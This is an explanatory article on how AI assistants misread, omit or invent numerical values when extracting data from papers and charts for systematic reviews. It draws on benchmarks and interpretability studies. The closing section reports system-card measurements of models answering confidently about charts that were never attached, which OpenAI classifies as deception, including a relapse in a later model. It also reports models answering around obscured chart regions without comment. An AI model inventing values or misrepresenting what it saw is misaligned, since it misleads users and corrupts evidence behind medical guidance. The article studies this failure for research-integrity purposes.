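# Fabricated data readings from AI assistants and the integrity of science

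## What a data reading is, and the ways it can be false

A data reading is a value that a person or an AI tool reports as stated or shown in a particular source, such as an average copied from a table, a height read off a bar chart, or a count of patients found in a paragraph of results. Scientists make such readings whenever they compare or combine published results from other people, and they have always made some mistakes. In the last few years, many have begun to use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for this work. An assistant can misread a number, as a person can. It can also return a number for a quantity that the source does not contain, in the same format as a correct answer.

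Medicine depends heavily on accurate data readings. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) point out in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that most clinical guidelines, including blood pressure targets and vaccination schedules, are based on reviews that combine the results of relevant studies. Reviewers have to copy numbers out of those studies, and the human work against which AI tools are compared is itself imperfect. Methodological studies cited in the paper found errors in around 15% of the items that reviews extracted, mostly minor ones such as rounding mistakes.

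### From a bar in a chart to a clinical guideline

*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) uses a small trial as a worked example. It is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international research network that reviews medical evidence. In the trial, the 25 people who received an experimental treatment averaged 32.1 on the outcome scale afterwards, and the 22 who received a comparator averaged 28.3. Suppose the published paper shows these averages as two bars, and somebody needs the height of the first one.

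That person is probably working on a systematic review, a structured attempt to answer one question from all the good studies that have tested it. The team writes a protocol in advance, searches databases, screens what it finds against fixed criteria, copies the data from each study that qualifies, assesses the quality of those studies and, where it can, combines their results statistically. Reviewers call the copying step data extraction, which Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, defines as transcribing data from primary studies into standardized tables. Two people may extract the data independently and then settle their differences, which is called double extraction, or one may extract and another verify.

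So 32.1 goes into a row of the extraction sheet. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, describes the sheet as the historical record of where each value came from. The analysts also take their inputs from it. From here on, almost everyone works from the sheet rather than the paper.

To include an average in the analysis, the analysts also need the number of participants and the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. The standard error measures how uncertain the average itself is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so it shrinks as the group grows. The example trial reports neither the standard deviation nor the standard error, but it does report a 95% confidence interval (a range of uncertainty around the average) from 30.0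 to 34.2. From that interval, Higgins and colleagues calculate a standard deviation of 5.09 for the treated group. The standard error is then 5.09 divided by 5, or about 1.02.

Trials often measure the same thing on different scales. Studies of depression, for example, use many questionnaires. Reviewers therefore convert each result into an effect size, a number on a scale that all the studies share. One common effect size is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Here the difference is 3.8 and the standard deviation across both groups is about 4.6, so the effect size is about 0.8.

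A meta-analysis produces a pooled estimate, which is a weighted average of the effect sizes from all the trials, with more weight on the more precise ones. Analysts must decide, for example, whether to assume that the true effect differs from trial to trial. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise them to check whether the findings change under different decisions. Finally, a guideline panel considers the pooled estimate, together with a rating of how far to trust it, and writes a recommendation that doctors follow without ever seeing the bar.

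Journals send both the trial and the review to outside experts for peer review before deciding whether to publish them. But Li and colleagues warn that peer reviewers, editors and users of reviews rarely detect errors made at extraction, which is why Cochrane requires double extraction of outcome data.

AI tools are now used at nearly every point on this route. Many of them use a language model, which is a program trained on very large datasets to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a single character) in a sequence, according to training slides from Cochrane. Such a model has no fixed rule for finding a sample size. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* describes model outputs as probabilistic because they come from learned statistical patterns in language, so the same request can produce different answers. A vision-language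 model takes images as well as text and answers in text. When a user asks for the height of a bar, the model produces "32" the same way it produces any other word, unless the tool around it runs separate measuring software.

A plot digitizer, the older kind of program that Li and colleagues suggest for figures, works differently. The user sets the axes and the scale, and the program calculates every value from a position on the image.

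Publishers' rules give one indication of where reviewers use the newer AI tools. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence reviews. Reviewers may use AI with human oversight if they can show that it does not compromise the review, and they should declare it wherever it makes or suggests judgements. These uses include deciding which studies are eligible, assessing bias, extracting numbers, synthesising findings across studies, rating certainty, and drafting summaries of the evidence.

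A list of things to declare doesn't measure what people do. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and Sheppard, 2026) examined 188 reviews that carried an AI statement. Three quarters reported using language models, but authors used AI and other automation tools mainly to write the manuscript. The sample excludes reviews whose authors used AI without disclosing it. The use of AI for data extraction seems to be at an earlier stage than its use for writing. Cochrane is now testing two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, for screening and data extraction in roughly 15 updates of its own reviews, according to Gartlehner in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*. Surveys of reviews also miss uses outside reviews, such as a chemist pasting a plot into a chat window and asking for the yield at 40 degrees.

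### A value and a claim about its source

A data reading has two parts, a value and a claim about what the value measures and where it appears. The number 32.1, for example, becomes a reading when someone claims that the second figure of a paper shows it as the average score of the treated group at the end of the trial. Either part can be false while the other is correct.

A data reading is a claim about what the document says, and only indirectly about the world. Li and colleagues apply this distinction to extraction forms, advising that they ask whether the article reported that participants were masked to the treatment, rather than whether participants were masked. If the trial's authors mistyped 31.2 as 32.1, a reading of 32.1 is true. The paper is wrong, and someone ought to notice, but the person or tool that read it did so correctly.

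Readings go wrong in three basic ways. A *misread value* is based on the source but has the wrong number, unit, group or statistic. An *omitted value* is in the source, but the tool fails to report it. An *invented value* has no basis in the source; the tool supplies it because the request called for an answer.

An omission counts as a false reading even though it gives no number, because "not reported" is a claim about the source, and that claim is false if the value is in a table on page six. Omissions made up most of the errors counted in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, a test of language models on data extraction for meta-analysis. An omission is easy to confuse with an abstention, a model's statement that it cannot give the value asked for. Abstention is the right output when the paper lacks the value. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark,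 Barton and colleagues, 2025) credits a tool for identifying that a value is missing and counts a failure to do so as an error.

Published studies use other categories, so anyone comparing their results has to check how each study defines its terms. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* uses "confabulation" only for output with no basis in the data presented to the model, and "error" for data that the model handles, presents or omits in a misleading manner. Invented values are therefore confabulations, while the other two kinds of false reading are errors. The paper avoids the more familiar "hallucination" because the word implies perception and consciousness. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* has six categories, including fabrication, omission and misinterpretation, and treats anything the reviewers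 cannot verify in the source materials as hallucination.

Research on charts uses the term "fabrication" more loosely. *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) lists "value fabrication" among the faults of vision-language models and defines it as producing incorrect numerical values. That definition covers both reading a bar one gridline too high and reporting a bar that isn't in the chart. Someone who checks the chart can find the right value for the misread bar, but the invented bar has no right value, and the correct entry was "not reported". A "fabrication rate" from a chart benchmark and a "confabulation rate" from a study of data extraction may therefore measure different things.

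### Hard cases

These definitions are easy to apply to a typing error but harder to apply to the entries in real extraction sheets, as six cases show.

The top of the bar falls a little under halfway between the gridlines at 30 and 35, and a person with a ruler records 32. The true average is 32.1, but the reading shouldn't count as false. Li and colleagues accept figures as a source when the numbers are not available elsewhere, though they prefer software to a ruler because it is more accurate. An estimate like this has an implied margin of error, and it is a true reading if it falls within that margin and the sheet marks it as an estimate from a figure. The width of the margin depends on the chart and is somewhat arbitrary, so it is best to fix it before scoring anyone's readings. A reading of 34 is outside any sensible margin and counts as misread. A reading of 32.14 is closer to the truth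 than 32, but if the sheet presents it as a number printed in the paper, the claim about its source is false even though the value is acceptable.

Another kind of misread value is a standard error recorded as a standard deviation. Suppose the paper prints "32.1 (1.02)", a footnote identifies the number in brackets as the standard error, and the tool copies 1.02 into the column for standard deviations. This is a serious error because it makes the participants look far more alike than they were and the treatment look far more effective. Higgins and colleagues call the mistake, which long predates AI, "particularly misleading". Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson place it among the most common statistical errors in meta-analyses in *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*.

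Trial papers sometimes mislabel one statistic as the other. If the footnote wrongly labels 1.02 as a standard deviation, a tool that copies the number and label has made a true reading of a mistaken paper. A careful reviewer would still query it, since other trials on the same scale would show standard deviations several times larger. But that query is a judgement about the trial, so the reviewer should record it as a judgement in the sheet and leave the original reading visible.

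A tool can take a number from the wrong arm of a trial for much the same reason. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* records, among other errors, a tool that gave 10% as the share of men in the intervention group, when the right value was 5% and 10% was the figure for the whole trial. A quick check can seem to confirm this kind of mistake, because someone who searches the paper for "10%" will find it. In the example trial, a tool that swapped the arms would enter 28.3 for the treated group and 32.1 for the comparator. Both numbers are in the paper, but swapping them reverses the direction of the effect. Trials with three or more arms offer more chances for error, since one placebo group may serve as the comparison for several doses of a drug.

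Honest practice comes closest to invention when a standard deviation is missing, as it often is in published papers. If no calculation from the reported figures can recover it and the trial's authors cannot supply it, Higgins and colleagues allow reviewers to impute it, which means filling the gap with an assumed value. The simplest way is to borrow a value from another study, and they mention two case studies in which this gave approximately correct results. They say that imputation may be reasonable for a small proportion of the studies, but that reviewers should not impute when most of the standard deviations are missing, and should test how much the result depends on the assumption.

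Now suppose an AI tool fills the gap with 5.1 and does not mention having done so. The number may be a sensible estimate, but as a reading it is invented, because the sheet presents it as a value the paper reports, and the paper reports no such value. A statistician might have chosen the same number but would have labelled it as an estimate, so that a colleague could try 4 or 7 instead and see how the pooled estimate changes. Higgins and colleagues note that in a meta-analysis of effect sizes like the one above, borrowing too high a value biases the result toward no effect. Nobody can test for that bias without knowing which values were borrowed.

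The 5.09 that Higgins and colleagues calculate from the confidence interval falls between the two. The paper does not print it, but it is based on the paper, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Li and colleagues ask reviewers to distinguish clearly between data taken from a source document and data they calculated, and to record the calculations. 5.09 is a sound entry with that record, but without it, a checker who looks for 5.09 in the paper will not find it and may well conclude that the tool made it up.

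A tool may take a number from a paper's abstract and attribute it to a table, a case that fits none of the three kinds neatly. If the table contains a different value, the tool has misread the table. Such disagreements do occur within a single paper, and Li and colleagues tell review teams to specify in advance which part of a report they will rely on when its parts conflict. If the table contains the same value, the entry does not harm the analysis. If the table gives no value for that quantity, the tool has the right number but the wrong source. This is a lesser fault than inventing the number, but a checker who looks at the table will find no support for the entry and cannot tell from the table whether the paper supports it elsewhere.

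In the last case, the invented value happens to be correct. A paper reports a standard deviation of 5.1 in a table, but the user uploads the paper without that page. The model outputs 5.1 anyway, because trials on this scale tend to have standard deviations near 5. The answer would pass an accuracy test, but it is still invented, because the model would have output 5.1 even if the table had contained 9.3.

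An invented value that happens to be right does no harm in its own row of the sheet, and the pooled estimate comes out as it should. But a tool that fills gaps with typical values will be right about typical trials and wrong about the unusual ones, which reviewers need to identify. It will also tend to make a set of trials look more uniform than it is. An accuracy score that counts invented values as successes when they happen to be right will overstate how well the tool reads, most of all for quantities that are easy to guess. Nobody can establish that an invented value is right without opening the paper, which is the work the user hoped to avoid. Deliberate data fabrication, which Li and colleagues class as scientific misconduct, requires a person who knowingly makes up results, whereas an invented value can enter a review even though everyone involved acted in good faith.

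Users probably cannot learn to recognise invented readings from the output alone. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated survey of extraction tools, collects reports of language models making up participant numbers, especially where the text omits information or only implies it. The survey attributes part of the difficulty to how generative models work. Earlier extraction methods typically picked out exact matches in the text, so when the answer was wrong, the user could still look at the passage and reject it. A generative model composes its answer, and the answer alone does not lead back to any passage.

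When an AI tool enters 5.1 in a cell, it may have copied the number from a table, calculated it from a confidence interval, taken it from another trial or the wrong group, or generated it because it is a plausible value. The cell looks the same in every case. A cell marked "not reported" is also ambiguous because the paper may lack the value or the tool may have missed it.

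## How AI models read values off plots, and where they go wrong

The correct procedure for reading a number off a plot is simple enough to write as a formula, and the formula helps in understanding the mistakes AI models make.

### Measuring a point

Measuring a point with digitising software takes five steps. First, the person finds the right axis, since a figure may have several panels and a panel may have two vertical scales. Then they calibrate the software by clicking on two tick marks and entering their values, which sets how many units each pixel represents. Next, they locate the mark itself, such as the top of a bar or the centre of a dot, and use the legend to identify its group. Finally, the software interpolates, calculating the value from the mark's position relative to the two ticks.

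Say the ticks have the values A and B and lie a and b pixels up the image, and the mark lies p pixels up. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so:

value = A + (B − A) × (p − a) / (b − a)

On an axis 400 pixels long that runs from 0 to 50, a mark 240 pixels up is three fifths of the way along, so its value is 30. Each pixel is worth 0.125 units, so a click 8 pixels too high adds 1 unit, which is about 3% of a reading of 30 but 20% of a reading of 5. The formula also works if the axis has 50 at the bottom and 0 at the top. B − A is then negative, and the same mark correctly gives 20.

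On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios:

value = A × (B / A)^((p − a) / (b − a))

Suppose the axis is again 400 pixels long but runs from 1 to 10,000, so that every 100 pixels multiplies the value by ten. A mark 240 pixels up has a value of about 251. The same 8-pixel slip turns this into 302, which is 20% too high, and the error would be 20% anywhere on the axis. A reader can also interpolate as if the axis were linear, which gives 550 instead of 316 for the point halfway between the ticks at 100 and 1,000.

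Small reading errors affect error bars most because the bars are short. In the example trial from the Cochrane handbook, the treated group's standard error was 1.02. On the linear axis above, an error bar of that length extends about 8 pixels from the top of the bar. Someone who places its end 2 pixels too high records 1.27 instead, and the standard deviation calculated from it rises from 5.1 to about 6.4. The same 2-pixel error in the height of the main bar would change the average by less than 1%.

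Some programs automate these steps but keep them separate. *SALSA* (2026) describes software for summarising literature in which one component finds the axes and tick labels and calibrates the pixels, while another traces each plotted series and matches it to the legend. If a reading looks wrong, the user can correct the axis limits or relabel a series. The software can also send the figure to a vision-language model, but then the user has no intermediate results to correct.

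### How a model does it without measuring

A vision-language model reads a chart without a separate calibration step. It divides the image into small squares and turns each one into a token, here a long list of numbers. It then processes these tokens together with the words of the question through a stack of layers. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) looked for the parts of this process that a correct reading depends on. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 500 synthetic bar charts whose category names were nonsense words, so the models had little to guess from. In both set-ups, one image token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so an 8-pixel slip is smaller than a single square.

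Their method, activation patching, uses pairs of charts that differ in one respect, such as a bar that is one tick taller in the second chart. The researchers run the model on the first chart and save its activations, the numbers inside its layers. They then run it on the second chart, overwrite the activations at chosen positions with the saved ones, and check how far the model's preference moves back toward the first chart's answer. If M is the log-probability of the first chart's answer minus the log-probability of the second chart's answer, the restoration score is:

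R = (M with patch − M on second chart) / (M on first chart − M on second chart)

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original preference, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Patching only the tokens around the changed top of the bar gave an average restoration of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, even though the body covered more than twice as many tokens. So both models depend mostly on where the bar ends.

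The legend matters in earlier layers. Patching its tokens in the first layers could restore the right series, but by the middle layers much of this effect had moved to the words in the question that name the series. To test whether the two were connected, Niu and colleagues restored the legend's activations early and then reset those question words at a deeper layer. Restoration fell from 0.97 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.91 to 0.70 in InternVL, while resetting other positions made little difference.

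Their last experiment concerns calibration. Suppose a bar reads 20 on an axis with ticks every 5. It would read 25 if it grew by one tick, 40 if the numbers on the axis doubled, and 50 with both changes. The researchers took the bar's activations from the chart with the taller bar and the axis's activations from the chart with the doubled scale, and inserted both into a run on the original chart. Neither source chart has 50 as its answer, but among the four possible answers, InternVL ranked the combined value highest in 99.6% of 500 cases and Qwen did so in 90.8%. The models seem to represent bar height and axis scale separately and then combine them, roughly as the linear formula does.

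These findings describe only successful readings, because the researchers analysed only charts on which both models answered every version correctly. In the last experiment, 4,903 of 10,000 sets of charts met that condition. The charts were tidy vertical bar charts with whole-number values and an axis starting at zero. Commercial models are much larger and may work differently, and the study does not show what happens inside any model when it misreads a crowded published figure.

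The accuracy figures from before the filtering do suggest, though, that calibration was the weak step even on charts this simple. When the researchers changed a bar's height or swapped two legend entries, each model read both versions correctly in about 95% of the pairs. When they changed the scale of the axis, Qwen did so in 72% of the pairs and InternVL in 85%.

### Readings from published figures

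The best evidence on how well models read single values from real figures comes from *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested sixteen models on 1,119 values from figures in 1,066 biology preprints. The preprints' authors had deposited the data behind the figures, so the researchers could calculate each correct answer instead of relying on someone's reading of the plot. A typical question asks for the height of one named bar in one panel.

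The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the correct value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.1% and 60.2% at the same tolerances, and the weakest model, an experimental one from DeepSeek, scored 28.6% and 17.0%. Every model's score fell by 11 to 24 percentage points when the tolerance tightened. More expensive models weren't always more accurate. Kimi K3 cost over seventy times as much per question as GPT-5.6 Luna and scored 21 points lower at the 5% tolerance.

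Zhang and colleagues inspected a selection of wrong answers and traced many to interpolation. Models usually recognised a logarithmic axis but could not place a mark accurately between its ticks. One model answered 300 when the correct value was 252.59. On the 400-pixel logarithmic axis above, those values are between 7 and 8 pixels apart, while a 2% tolerance allows an error of less than one pixel.

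Another common error was to report the nearest tick. One bar had a value of 4.99 and visibly passed the last labelled tick, at 4. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4, and only three answered 5. These errors don't average out as random ones might. If a treated group at 31 and a comparator at 29 are both read as 30, the difference disappears. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a test on figures from materials science, found a related problem in several of the stronger models, which gave less precise numbers than the figures supported.

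Models also have trouble finding the right mark. Among the five most common chart types in PlotGround, every model did worst on either scatter plots or volcano plots, which are scatter plots biologists use to show how strongly many genes or proteins responded. The question names one labelled point, and the model has to find it among many others.

Accuracy on an arbitrary published figure is probably lower than these scores. The pipeline that built the benchmark favoured large, uncrowded marks. An AI agent also read each value off the figure, and the pipeline dropped the question if the reading was off by 15% or more. This step was meant to catch wrongly matched data, but it would also remove questions where the agent simply misread the figure.

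A model can read plots more accurately if it measures positions in the image. Zhang and colleagues gave 500 reworded questions to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, with the text and figures of each paper. Using Claude Sonnet 5, the agent answered 90.0% of them to within 5%. In most runs it cropped and enlarged the panel and then measured pixel positions, much as digitising software does. Claude Sonnet 5 alone had scored 74.4% in the main test, but the two tests also differed in wording, context and image resolution, so measurement may not explain the whole gain. The agent reached 97.4%, at about a quarter of the cost, when it was given the deposited data tables instead of the figures.

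The researchers also found eight figures that disagreed with their deposited data, such as a bar that ended near 7.7 when the data implied 8.28. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading matched the figure in all eight cases, so the errors were in the papers.

A reading that is off by 5% would count as correct on most of the scores quoted here, but errors of that size can greatly change an effect size. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) gives the example of two groups with averages of 20 and 22 and a standard deviation of 5, which make an effect size of 0.40. If a tool misreads each average by 5% in opposite directions, the effect size becomes either −0.02 or 0.82, depending on which average it reads too high.

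### What a benchmark score leaves out

CharXiv is a popular benchmark of 2,323 charts from scientific preprints. Its descriptive questions ask for details such as the highest labelled tick on an axis, and its reasoning questions require some inference from the chart. As Zhang and colleagues point out, none of the questions require models to recover plotted values in open-ended form. A model could therefore score very well on CharXiv and still be poor at interpolating between ticks. A high score also doesn't show whether the model's readings are within 2% or 10% of the true values, or whether it can measure an error bar and tell a standard error from a standard deviation.

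Low scores can also mislead. In *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution*, Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on CharXiv's descriptive questions and three other benchmarks. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the expected text. They left the models unchanged and had another AI system repeatedly rewrite the code around them, including the prompt, the length limit and the clean-up of the output. Average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 41.3%. On CharXiv, Qwen3-VL-2B went from 38.3% to 66.4%, while SmolVLM2 gained only 2.3 points.

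Many of the original "errors" were correct numbers inside a long sentence or followed by a percent sign. Others were real misreadings, such as when one model answered 28% and the value was 38. Anyone who quotes an exact-match score as a rate of misreading is therefore counting some formatting faults as false values. The starting program was deliberately naive, so we can infer little about a well-built tool from the size of the gain.

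The scoring of these readings can also be wrong. Carstensen compared nine vision-language models with DePlot, an older model built to convert charts into tables, on 300 synthetic charts. All nine beat DePlot, scoring 79.1% to 96.0% against its 74.3%. An earlier version of the paper had also claimed that every model tested on a second benchmark beat DePlot. Carstensen withdrew that claim after finding that the scoring program had compared most replies with the years labelling the bars instead of the bars' lengths. On the corrected scores, four of the six models tested on that benchmark fell below DePlot.

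Even the corrected score does not account for which group a number belongs to, so a model that swapped the values for the treated group and the comparator would get full marks. Scores also depend heavily on the tolerance. On the second benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.4% with a 10% tolerance and 40.4% with a 1% tolerance. Some charts in the first benchmark have their values printed next to the bars, so the model only has to copy text.

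A reviewer usually needs several numbers from each figure, all of them correct. *PlotChain* (2026) tested models on engineering plots with more than one value per item. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got around 78–80% of the individual values right, but Gemini got every value right on only 72.0% of the items and GPT-4.1 on 68.4%.

Specialised charts are harder still. *Chartography* (2026) reports that models scoring 80–90% on earlier academic benchmarks scored below 50% on its professional charts, which include survival curves and contour maps. The models could generally identify the chart and the relevant curve but often failed to match the answer to the right position on the axis. That result dates from August, and newer models have scored higher. The leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page puts Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%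 on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best reader of single values in PlotGround, scores 45%. Many of these tasks take several steps, so one misreading can make the answer wrong even when the rest of the reasoning is sound.

More tool use or reasoning doesn't reliably make models' readings more accurate. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran models three times on each of 161 questions about scientific images, with tools for inspecting the images and running code. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, answering 64% of the questions correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. According to *Chartography*, extra reasoning can build on a mistaken reading as easily as on a correct one.

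Error bars are the largest gap in this evidence. PlotGround covers bar heights, lines, labelled points and the quartiles of box plots, but not error bars. PlotPick's extraction tool prompts a model for error bars and their type, but Carstensen did not test that part. When a paper gives its results only in a figure, the error bars may be the only source of the standard deviation.

### Damaged charts, misleading charts and impossible questions

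Most benchmarks use clean images and answerable questions. Papers also contain scans, blurry screenshots and unusual axes, and users sometimes ask for information the chart doesn't show.

Shin and colleagues damaged 100 charts in ten ways and asked three models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the one false statement about each chart from a list. On the clean charts, ChatGPT-4o answered 70 questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88. Heavy motion blur cut the scores to 49, 45 and 77. Claude commented on the image quality or asked for clarification in 25 of those cases, ChatGPT in 6 and Gemini in none. Only the correct option counted, so a model apparently lost the mark if it asked for a better image, even though a reviewer would want that response.

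With other kinds of damage, the models seldom mentioned a problem. Under heavy pixelation, ChatGPT's score fell to 55, and it never commented on image quality. The researchers also covered up to 7% of each chart, choosing areas with important text such as axis labels, and scores fell to 60, 65 and 76. The models often answered from what remained visible without mentioning the covered part. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the published results for Claude and Gemini are identical for three kinds of heavy damage, including the number of comments on quality. This may be a copying error.

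A misleading design can change a model's answers about a chart even when the data are accurate and the image is sharp. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 charts, each drawn in a normal and a misleading version, using eight misleading designs such as cut-off axes and 3D pies. Ten models gave over 16,000 responses on a seven-point scale, and the study checked whether their answers shifted between the two versions. Upside-down axes shifted the answers of all ten models, stretched or squashed charts shifted those of nine, and cut-off axes shifted those of seven. The questions were about trends and comparisons, so the study did not directly measure misread values. But two labelled ticks are enough to read an upside-down axis correctly, so the mistake suggests that the models relied on how the line looked.

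A shift in the answer doesn't prove that the misleading version made it worse, since the first answer may have been wrong already. In Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, the researchers therefore compared both answers with the correct one. Their Deception Score is the average, over all pairs of charts, of:

|misleading-chart answer − correct answer| − |normal-chart answer − correct answer|

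With upside-down axes, GPT-4o's score was 1.97, meaning its answers were almost two points further from the truth on the seven-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.18. Stretched and squashed charts, which had affected nine models in the earlier study, had a significant effect on just one. The benchmark and most of the models had changed, so it would be unwise to rely on any exact ranking of the designs. The most useful result was that Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 0.099 to 0.024 when the system first wrote out the chart's axes and data in a structured form, then answered using both that record and the image.

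Models had the most trouble with questions that the chart couldn't answer. For *CHARTHAL*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,062 questions about charts from CharXiv, using a model for the first draft and human experts to check and refine the answers. The chart could answer only 239 of them. The others were irrelevant to the chart, asked for information that it didn't contain, or assumed something that it contradicted. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

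At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 70.71% on ordinary questions but only 34.46% overall, mostly because it did badly on questions the chart couldn't answer. It scored 29.07% when the information was missing and 19.52% when the question contradicted the chart. Qwen2.5-VL-72B read ordinary charts less well than GPT-5 but had the best overall score, 54.24%, because it more often recognised that a question had no answer. These are 2025 models, and an automated judge makes mistakes, but the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions is large. Asking a model for a bar that isn't in the figure is therefore much riskier than asking for one that is.

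### People with digitising software

People make errors with the software too, though careful users make small ones. A study of muscle metabolism, *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function*, took data from other groups' figures with WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used program. To check their accuracy, the researchers digitised 80 values from their own earlier papers, which differed from the original measurements by an average of 0.85%. This is close to a best case, since they knew the figures and the subject well.

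Carstensen cites a study of randomised trials with less favourable results. Two people read values from figures by eye and with software called Plot Digitizer. Their software readings agreed with the trial authors' data 75% and 73% of the time, compared with 66% and 69% for their estimates by eye, and took 47% less time. Agreement rates depend on how close a reading must be to count as agreeing, so these percentages do not conflict with an average error below 1%.

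Training people to read data off graphs can take little time. For *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, a study of time-series graphs, four researchers with varying experience spent about an hour on written instructions, a video and two practice graphs. The effects calculated from their readings were accurate, as the title indicates.

It is harder to establish how closely two people agree, because reviewers do not always keep their separate readings. *Efficacy of Epimedii Folium and related preparations in experimental osteoporosis*, a meta-analysis, took 116 of its 374 comparisons from graphs, including the error bars. Its authors could not calculate agreement afterwards because separate values from independent digitisations were not available. In *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data*, two reviewers independently measured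 28 bar charts, and the researchers averaged any differing values to create the reference standard for their automated tool. Averaging two readings gives a reasonable estimate but keeps any error that both people made.

Error bars are hard to read for people as well as for models. When bars were too short to see, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on Contrast Sensitivity in Schizophrenia* used the edges of the plotted symbols instead. A bar completely hidden by its symbol can extend no further than the symbol's edge, so the true spread may be much smaller than this estimate.

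None of these studies gave people and AI models the same figures and scored both against the underlying data. The closest comparison is the checking stage of PlotGround, in which four reviewers used WebPlotDigitizer to measure the target of each of the 1,205 candidate questions. They flagged 131 questions because their reading differed from the proposed answer by more than 2%, the target was ambiguous or the figure was unreadable. Their readings were therefore within 2% of the proposed answer on at least 89% of the questions, though some of those answers later turned out to be wrong. The best model scored 73.8% on the final set.

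The comparison favours the human reviewers. They had the proposed answers to check their readings against, while the models saw images that the researchers had shrunk to at most 1,600 pixels on the longer side, often with several panels in each. It also compares people who measured with models that mostly estimated by eye. When the Claude agent measured pixels, 90% of its answers fell within the 5% tolerance, and the median error among those was 0.39%, which is in the same range as careful human digitising.

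## Why models supply a value when there is nothing to read

A model that reads 30 for a bar at 32 has used the chart, even though its answer is slightly off. Testers can measure how often models answer without a chart by removing the images from an ordinary set of chart questions and counting how many the models still answer. Every value in those answers is invented, so the testers don't need to decide how much error to allow.

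### Chart questions without the charts

OpenAI ran this test on CharXiv, the benchmark of charts from scientific preprints. In its *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document published in August 2025, the company classified 87% of responses from o3, its previous reasoning model, as deceptive. For gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the figure was 9%. OpenAI uses "deception" for any reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Describing a chart that nobody attached fits that definition, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead.

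The drop followed training against this fault. OpenAI gave the model tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. Some were coding tasks without network access, some needed a web browser that returned only error codes, and some were user requests from which OpenAI had removed something important. OpenAI's example of such a request is a question about a missing image, so the training closely resembled the test.

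The gains were smaller on tests less like the training. AbstentionBench collects questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. The system card also gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly and declined only about 5%, so learning to report a missing image evidently did not teach it to decline when it didn't know a fact.

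Four months later, the improvement partly reversed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, breaks down the missing-chart results by how strictly the prompt specified the answer's format. It also reports how often the models were deceptive in other settings.

| Test (lower is better) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart removed, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
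| Chart removed, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI traced part of the relapse to prompts such as "Only output an integer". A model cannot follow that instruction and also report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 usually followed it. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 scored almost the same under the strict and lenient formats, and GPT-5.2 scored 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 even under the lenient one. GPT-5.1's 34% can't be compared directly with gpt-5-thinking's 9%, because the December document describes its measure as whether the model attempts an answer, while the August one counts responses classified as deceptive.

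The last row of the table shows that an average over all uses reveals little about this fault. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.2 was the most honest of the three models in ordinary traffic, but that traffic presumably contains few questions about absent charts. A reviewer who uploads forty papers may well have one file that lost its figures in transfer. These models are all about a year old, but it is still true of newer ones that a model can get worse in this respect while getting better at nearly everything else, so a test of last year's version is poor evidence about this year's.

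### A form with no place for "not reported"

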